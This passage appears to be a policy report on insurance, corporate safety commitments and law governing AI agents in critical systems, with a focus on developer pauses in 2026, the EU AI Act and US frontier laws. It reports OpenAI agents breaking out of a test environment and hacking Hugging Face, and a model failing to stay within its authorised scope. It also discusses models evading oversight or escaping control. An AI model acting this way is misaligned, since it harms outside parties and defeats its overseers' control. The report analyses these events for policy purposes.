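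A few companies now sell insurance specifically for AI, including the start-ups Armilla AI and Testudo, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. When Trout wrote in 2025, these policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents that hurt customers, where, according to his framework, insurers can add the least value.

Cover for critical systems is much weaker. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from critical infrastructure failure, and that they cap the payout on any one claim. The economy is therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Insurers currently have little financial reason to ask whether an AI agent could black out a country, because they would not pay for most of the damage.

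Trout and colleagues believe policies worth billions of dollars for a single company are possible by 2030, if insurers cooperate on standards, testing and incident data. They don't expect records of past losses to be enough to set prices. The length of the tasks agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so last year's losses may come from agents that companies have since replaced. They suggest insurers set prices partly by testing the agents directly, much as cyber insurers can hire people to try to break into a customer's network. Several of these researchers work for insurers or brokers that would profit from such a market.

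### A thousand customers and one model

Insurance normally works because customers have accidents independently of one another. If an insurer covers a thousand houses, a few burn down each year and the premiums from the rest pay for them. But a thousand utilities that rely on one AI model could all fail at once, like houses with the same faulty wiring. More than 80 percent of AI deployments depend on just three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues, so correlated failure is a danger for the whole market.

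Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why more customers do not solve this. Let *q* be the chance of a shared failure in a given year, *I* the average loss per customer in an ordinary year, and *S* the average loss in a year with a shared failure. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)².

The number of customers does not appear in this formula, so adding customers cannot bring the variance down to zero.

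Suppose *I* is $1 million, *S* is $50 million and *q* is 1 percent. The expected loss is about $1.5 million per customer. An insurer that charges a thousand utilities that amount collects $1.5 billion a year but would have to pay $50 billion after a shared failure. With ten thousand utilities, it collects $15 billion but would have to pay $500 billion. It could build up reserves over many years, but the failure might happen in the first year.

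Insurers can limit what they pay, buy insurance themselves, or ask the government to cover the worst cases. They can also exclude failures that affect many customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by the failure of a model provider. This helps insurers stay in business, but it would also leave them with no money at stake in preventing a fault that hits hundreds of utilities at once, which is one of the main reasons to worry about AI in critical systems.

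Xu and colleagues also argue that nobody can properly insure a general-purpose agent as such. An insurer needs records of similar work, and the more things it has to track about the agent's behaviour, the more records it needs. That number has a limit for an agent with one job, restricted permissions and a maximum number of steps, but not for an agent that may do anything. Insurers would therefore have a commercial reason to ask a grid company to confine its agent to one defined role. This is one of the better reasons to think a market could limit delegation.

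Xu and colleagues' evidence for the method is still limited. Among simulated customers, a single price for everyone overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged financial companies by up to $55,000. Prices based on what each agent did, and for whom, cut the average error from $17,700 to $569. However, the researchers calculated the losses with their own rules, because no insurer has published real claims history for AI agents. The simulation therefore shows how unfair a single price could be, but not how well the method would predict real losses.

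### Safer agents, and more of them

Insurance may also lead companies to hand decisions to AI faster. Xu and colleagues complain that routine human review reduces the benefits of automation. They would have a person step in only when the review is expected to reduce claims by more than it costs, and let insurance cover the rest. Trout and colleagues say that insurance enables new technology. Fear of errors has made many business leaders hesitate, and if insurance removes that fear, it removes one of the few market forces now slowing companies down.

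Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Suppose 100 utilities each use an agent that has a 1 percent chance of causing a blackout in a given year, so the country can expect one blackout a year. An insurer's conditions cut the chance to half a percent, but being able to buy insurance persuades another 300 utilities to use the agent. The country can now expect two blackouts a year, even though each utility's use of the agent is safer.

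Premiums would discourage some of those 300 utilities from using the agent, but with the present limits and exclusions, they would not cover all the harm. If they did, the extra blackouts might be worth accepting for cheaper power. But even a perfect premium would reflect only the blackouts, not the growing difficulty of running the grid without the agent.

### Bonds and disclosure

Investors could take on some of the risks that are too large for insurers. With a *catastrophe bond*, they put money into a protected account and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes to cover the losses. Otherwise, the investors get it back. A developer with a dangerous product would have to offer higher interest, which would give it a reason to make the product safer.

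Tomei and colleagues think large AI accidents may create a market for such bonds. They also point out that the payout, which depends on a predefined trigger, may not match the actual losses. A bond that pays out when a million homes lose power for a day would pay nothing if 900,000 lost power for a week.

Disclosure works through the price of a company's shares and loans. Tomei and colleagues describe how an investor might value an AI project:

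risk-adjusted value = *E*(*X*) − λσ(*X*).

*E*(*X*) is the expected return, σ(*X*) measures how uncertain it is, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a company's project has an expected return of $100 million, σ(*X*) appears to be $40 million, and λ is 0.5. The project is worth $80 million to the investor. If the company has to disclose that its agent nearly caused several accidents, the investor may raise σ(*X*) to $120 million, which lowers the value to $40 million. The company then finds it harder to raise money until it fixes the agent.

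The formula includes only gains and losses that reach the investor, so *E*(*X*) leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. If neither a court nor a regulator would make the company pay for a blackout, full disclosure could even reassure investors. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society.

### A loss that nobody can claim for

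Insurance works best for losses that have a definite time, place, cause and amount, have a calculable probability, and strike many customers independently. A blackout caused by an AI agent meets some of these conditions, but the gradual loss of people's ability to run the grid meets almost none.

If a grid company's last engineers with experience of running the grid manually retire over ten years, an insurance claim could not give a date for the loss. Households would still have electricity, so they would have no damage to sue over. The cause would be spread across many decisions by managers, competitors, software firms and students who chose other careers. Trout notes that, without significant changes to the law, courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many of the harms that arise when numerous AI agents interact, because victims could not show who caused them. It would also be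 impossible to calculate how much money would compensate a country for losing the ability to reverse its reliance on AI.

Insurers have struggled even with slow harms that ended in identifiable injuries. Workers who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s could eventually get a diagnosis and sue, but the largest lawsuits came decades later. By then, higher premiums could not change how anyone had behaved, and some of the firms responsible no longer existed. Trout adds that the people who set an insurer's prices may charge too little for such risks, because they win business now and their successors deal with the claims.

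Premiums might even encourage companies to give up control of their AI systems. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than engineers, an insurer that looks only at this year's expected claims would charge a grid company less for full automation than for letting engineers overrule the agent. This incentive would grow as the agent improved. In Catalini and colleagues' terms, liability would raise the company's verification budget only for mistakes it could later be made to pay for.

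An insurer that covered very large blackouts would have some reason to resist this, because engineers who can restart the grid by hand would shorten a blackout and reduce the claims. The insurer might pay for regular drills or require them. Governments would first have to stop insurers from excluding critical infrastructure, as Trout proposes. Even then, insurance would protect human control only where losing it leads to larger claims. It would not protect a welfare office's ability to decide cases without its AI system, because the office owes nobody damages for losing that ability.

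## How AI developers have acted under commercial pressure

Companies face outside pressure from insurers and courts, but they also govern themselves. This internal governance matters most at the few companies that develop the leading AI models, because banks, utilities and governments build most of their agents on those models. In 2026, two of these developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, repeatedly had to choose between safety measures and speed in public view.

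The companies supplied most of what outsiders know about these choices. A developer has reason to publicise a pause and to keep quiet about a test it skipped, so the public record probably makes developers look more careful than they are. The record can also miss restraint, such as when managers quietly cancel a project. The cases below therefore show what developers sometimes do under pressure, but not how often they put safety first.

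### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

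Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. The company blamed a "collective action problem". It said that if it paused and its rivals did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition it expected, and said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely.

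In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

- Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger line. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and by the time a long laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
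- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND has described a level of security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

The uncertain tests are the weakest of these reasons for dropping a pause. Anthropic had already dealt with uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, at what it calls reasonable cost. The last reason is stronger, because waiting for safeguards that nobody can build would mean stopping indefinitely. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic gave Business Insider a blunter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

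The change did not immediately make Anthropic's models less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, finds that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. But Anthropic turned some future requirements, such as a demanding standard for protecting models from theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow these if other developers do not.

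People still disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone involved in the revision argues that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The writer admits that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and holds the company responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider developers' safety commitments worthless.

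Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic had reserved the right to change its promise and people outside the company had relied on it anyway. Changes to the policy don't require any outsider's agreement. The chief executive and another senior official propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to protect its public mission. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

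### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic kept some promises that depend on what its rivals do. In these promises, *highly capable* describes a model that could greatly speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
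| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence shows that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, the leading team takes fewer precautions when the second team is close behind. Anthropic has already stated in writing that it would do the same.

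A conditional promise can still be useful. If every developer made one and could see the others keeping theirs, each would have a reason to keep its own. But Anthropic's promise depends on "strong evidence" about all its competitors, so a single competitor that refuses inspection can release Anthropic from it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software newsletter Tech Trenches, made this objection to a similar Anthropic pledge in June that applied only if every rival slowed down too.

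Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They need approval from the board and the trust only if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must invite outside reviewers if the report covers a highly capable model and omits a lot of important information. In a separate review about once a year, outsiders check whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

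The trust may also be weaker than it looks. After a close reading of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders hold a special class of share and can overrule the trust if employees side with them.

Employees may be the better check. Most receive the full risk reports, they can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to stop former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The possibility of resignation gives employees the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a company that needs researchers has to care whether they leave. That control would weaken as AI systems took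 over more of the research.

### OpenAI's pauses

In June 2026, OpenAI opposed leaving the pace of AI to individual companies, saying that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI was voluntarily slowing down.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, it said that this pause had lasted two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller experiments continued. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it restarted the large run on 28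 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller runs.

OpenAI had separately slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it might be too good at cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer had slowed its own model for that reason. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company always meant to release Astra. Agence France-Presse reported that the release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the slowdown became public.

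In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than a two-week pause in training, because a model that is ready to sell is worth more to a company than an experiment it can repeat next month. But the same fault would also have worried customers, since a grid company, for example, would be unlikely to buy an agent that opens switches without permission.

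### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April but declined to release it publicly because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. It also reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day it was announced, despite the decision not to release it publicly.

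On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

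Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make the next one more capable. The wait gives researchers time to study the model. Safety and security research is exempt.

| Company | What it held back in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks |
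| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve its successor | 14 days |

Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

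These delays matter in this industry, though they are short compared with the time it takes to train an engineer or write a law. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic could see a rival releasing models while it waited, whether or not Google took enough care with them.

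### What waiting costs

Anthropic's share filing gives some idea of the financial pressure on the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it was available, which Anthropic expected in December. Thezvi puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so this contract alone would take more than half of it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic has to pay most such bills even if its sales don't grow, and it warned investors that slow growth could leave it short of cash.

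Anthropic's SpaceX bill comes to about $4.3 billion over six weeks, but a pause wouldn't waste all of that money, because Anthropic could still use the computers to serve customers or run smaller experiments. A pause would hurt Anthropic more by delaying its next model, since a rival may already be selling a better one by then. Thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do more and more of its AI research. If so, Anthropic has a strong reason to keep any delay short.

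Investors seem to have tolerated the delay. Anthropic had mentioned it in the filing on 26 October and warned that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. It still raised $81 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November, according to Tech Trenches. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning Amodei announced the delay more widely. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, but it makes it hard to argue that they punished Anthropic for it.

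### Why the companies held back

A company can have several selfish reasons to pause.

Anthropic said it delayed pretraining partly to protect the next model's weights, the huge set of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights gets a product that was very expensive to develop. Any company would protect such an asset, so commercial self-interest is enough to explain this part of the delay.

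OpenAI also had legal reasons to act. Its agents had broken into other companies' computers, and another break-in would have exposed the company to more claims and investigations. It paused the kind of work that had gone wrong, as one would expect any business to do after a serious accident.

Reputation is a less straightforward incentive, because AI developers share one. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's model could bring public anger and strict rules for the whole industry. Each developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, as the owners of nuclear power stations do.

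A good safety record may also help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It is a real market mechanism, since skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where they work. But he offers only his own experience as evidence, and thezvi suspects that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job.

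The theory also has some support in Anthropic's history. The company says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. But companies gave up little by writing a framework. When Anthropic decided that pausing might put it behind its competitors, it dropped its pledge to pause instead of waiting for others to make the same pledge.

The remaining possible motive is conviction. To show it clearly, a company would have to give up something valuable without gaining any security, legal, reputational or hiring advantage. The Mythos delay comes closest, because Anthropic apparently gave up months of sales and part of its lead. But releasing a powerful hacking tool could also have led to lawsuits, so even this case doesn't show whether the company acted from conviction or self-protection. The people who made these decisions may have had both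 motives.

Sceptics see Anthropic's warnings as marketing. The company filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and called for a coordinated slowdown three days later. Amodei published another warning on 12 September, and Anthropic released a new Claude model ten days later. Tech Trenches lists these and similar coincidences but admits it cannot prove that anyone planned them. They are weak evidence, because a company that releases models so often will have a launch close to almost any statement it makes. The sceptics' stronger argument is that the delay affected a training run that outsiders could not see, while product releases continued.

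### Who could check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and outsiders may not learn when it starts. Tech Trenches still believes that the company changed something in its schedule, because a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk. The best reason for outsiders to trust the delay therefore comes from securities law, which is meant to protect investors and would not help show whether the six weeks made the model safer.

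Developers have also begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. Amodei promised evaluators access similar to an employee's and the freedom to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, METR found the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought about 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

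Only an insider could have produced that estimate, and it does not flatter a company that says progress is too fast. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Thezvi concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers are not giving evaluators the full access they promised because they also want to protect their trade secrets. Commercial pressure thus limits the inspections that would let rivals trust one another enough to slow down together. Strict confidentiality agreements might solve part of this problem, but evaluators would still need to publish enough for other companies to believe them.

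### Asking for rules that bind everyone

A company that fears its rivals will not wait can ask someone else to make them wait. Amodei (2026) did this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, using a phrase that AI company employees had used as the title of an open letter in July. He wrote that commercial incentives were making a race to the bottom worse and that AI was beginning to help build its successors. He also forecast, without giving a calculation, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

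His plan had three steps. Developers would admit independent evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Infobae points out that this commitment lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't require it to slow down. Anthropic later delayed its next model on its own, so the criticism is less fair now than it was in September. Competitors would still need government help to agree on a pace, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.

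Other executives quickly approved. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about the danger that worried Amodei most, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, when no customer was using them.

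Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and mentioned that Meta had delayed a model on its own, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a company will hold back an unsafe product out of self-interest. That argument may well be right about faults that would drive customers away, but it does not address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge, which was that a careful company might fall behind a careless one.

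Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and a Chinese state newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. But on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

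In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and would let authorities stop the training or release of models that lack adequate safeguards. Anthropic waits 14 days, less than a quarter of what he would require of all developers. If his proposal is sincere, the difference roughly measures how much extra caution one company thinks it cannot exercise alone. He also rejects the idea that liability would be enough, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

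Companies can also ask for regulation out of self-interest. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected to the essay because large developers can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules. A start-up covered by the proposed law would face the same 90-day wait with far less money, but the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. A rule that suits Anthropic could still make the public safer.

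A company's private requests to lawmakers may be more revealing than its public proposals. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the US Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model under this bill, and only if the model posed an immediate threat of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. An Anthropic official soon said the company would revise that provision, and in November Amodei argued that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's public proposal is much stricter than the draft. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have asked for what it thought Congress would pass.

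On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. OpenAI asked other developers to promise the same. According to Tech Trenches, the statement has no numerical limit or timetable, and there is nobody to enforce it.

These proposals all concern how developers build and release their most advanced models. The delays did not stop Anthropic from selling its existing models, and it released two more on 9 November. A grid company could still have put an agent in charge of its switches that month, and it would have decided for itself whether to keep enough engineers to take back control of them.

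## Laws and licensed auditors

A law can make a company pay for human control of its AI systems even when its customers, insurers and rivals give it no reason to. The European Union has passed a broad law covering organisations that use AI in infrastructure, credit, welfare and the courts, but most of the duties it gives them do not apply yet. American states have written rules mostly for the few companies that build the largest models.

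### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. The German regulator's guide, the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, names eight areas in which a system can count as high-risk. The Act then lists particular uses within each area, including these:

| Area | Examples of high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity |
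| Credit | Judging whether a person is creditworthy, except to detect fraud |
| Employment | Choosing applicants, promoting or dismissing staff, monitoring their work |
| Welfare | Deciding whether to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim public benefits |
| Policing | Judging how reliable evidence is, or how likely someone is to offend |
| Justice | Helping a judge to research facts and law and to apply the law |

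A grid company's switching agent probably belongs on this list, because the Act counts a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that advises the company on how many engineers to train probably doesn't belong on it. The boundary between such cases was still unsettled when the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

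The Act does not cover AI that serves only military purposes. Its introductory text also leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote. That would exclude Australia's Robodebt scheme, which divided a year's income by 26 when reclaiming benefits, even though the scheme seems to fit the welfare entry.

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

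- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The last item could matter a great deal for a power grid, where an agent can't safely stop unless there is a backup. A regulator could therefore interpret Article 14 as requiring a backup. But the article does not explicitly require one, and it sets no minimum number of people who can run the grid by hand.

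Article 26 sets separate duties for the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 26 does not explicitly require the deployer to test whether its overseers still catch errors after two years of approving good plans.

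A maker or deployer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a grid company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €300 million. Banned practices, such as some kinds of manipulation, carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, so a welfare office may face much smaller fines than a bank.

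Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, makers of listed high-risk systems outside biometrics can certify their own compliance. Knight Capital had also certified its own compliance a few months before its order software failed.

### Sixteen more months

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

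Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus's aims as simpler rules, a lighter burden on business and a response to acknowledged problems in putting the Act into practice. One such problem was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that makers would follow to comply. Without them, a company selling grid software would have had to guess what "effective" oversight meant and might have paid for the wrong design.

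One argument against the delay is that people judged by these systems, such as benefit claimants and job applicants, go without the new protections for another 16 months. Foxxe Labs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* calls this a period of "lighter-touch regulation". The original Act also exempted most systems already in use when the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. If that cut-off moves with the new date, a private utility that installs an agent in November 2027 could keep it outside the rules for years.

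The delay also comes as large organisations are quickly expanding their use of agents, according to McKinsey's survey. A rule about human oversight is easiest to follow while organisations still employ the people who can do the job, so a 16-month delay may lead to a greater loss of skills now than it would have a decade ago. Unfinished standards are a good reason to postpone detailed technical duties, but a much weaker reason to postpone the duty to train and empower the people who supervise the system.

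### American laws for model builders

California, New York and Illinois regulate *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
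| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework, report incidents, register with a new state office | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a framework, report incidents, register, and pay for a yearly independent audit | Registration in January 2027, framework and audit in January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

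Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models in every state.

The laws aim at sudden catastrophes. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act uses almost the same words.

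A grid agent with permission to open switches could open the wrong one and black out a country. The agent would have committed no crime and would not have escaped anyone's control, so the blackout may fall outside the definition even if it costs $5 billion. The gradual retirement of every engineer who could replace the agent certainly falls outside it, because that is not a single incident.

Developers in Illinois must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the law defines that term narrowly too. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and no report has put the damage near $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, and the deception had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

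According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can make it read documents on the premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls and describe any important departure from the rules. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

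The audit tests whether a developer follows its own framework. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight, but the developer decides how strict to be about each. An auditor could therefore report a company for breaking its commitments, but not for committing to too little. Even under this law, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

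That is still more than a company's word. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works. For example, an auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it claimed to run.

The fines are tiny for companies of this size. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a $3 million fine equals about 24 minutes of sales. Damage to their reputation and the attorney general's power to sue over false statements may deter companies more. Neither the New York nor the Illinois law gives victims a new right to sue, though they keep any claims they already had.

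### Hospitals, banks and agencies

A hospital, bank or utility that buys an AI agent has almost no duties under these frontier laws. It mainly has to follow the rules of its own sector, such as the SEC's market access rule for brokers or the New York utility regulator's order to list every use of AI. California also requires an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. Officials can use an inventory to find these systems, but the requirement doesn't limit how many decisions an agency hands over to them.

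Colorado's 2024 AI Act was broader, placing duties on both the makers and the users of systems that make important decisions about people. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and the state rewrote the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version relies on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

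A notice helps a rejected loan applicant challenge one decision, but it does little to preserve the bank's ability to make such decisions without the software. The American laws therefore impose closer checks on the developer's framework than on the buyer's staff, even though the buyer decides whether those staff keep their skills.

### Congress and the states

Federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, state law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's may be pre-empted where they conflict with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission lacked the authority to override such state laws. By the end of November no federal statute had settled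 the matter.

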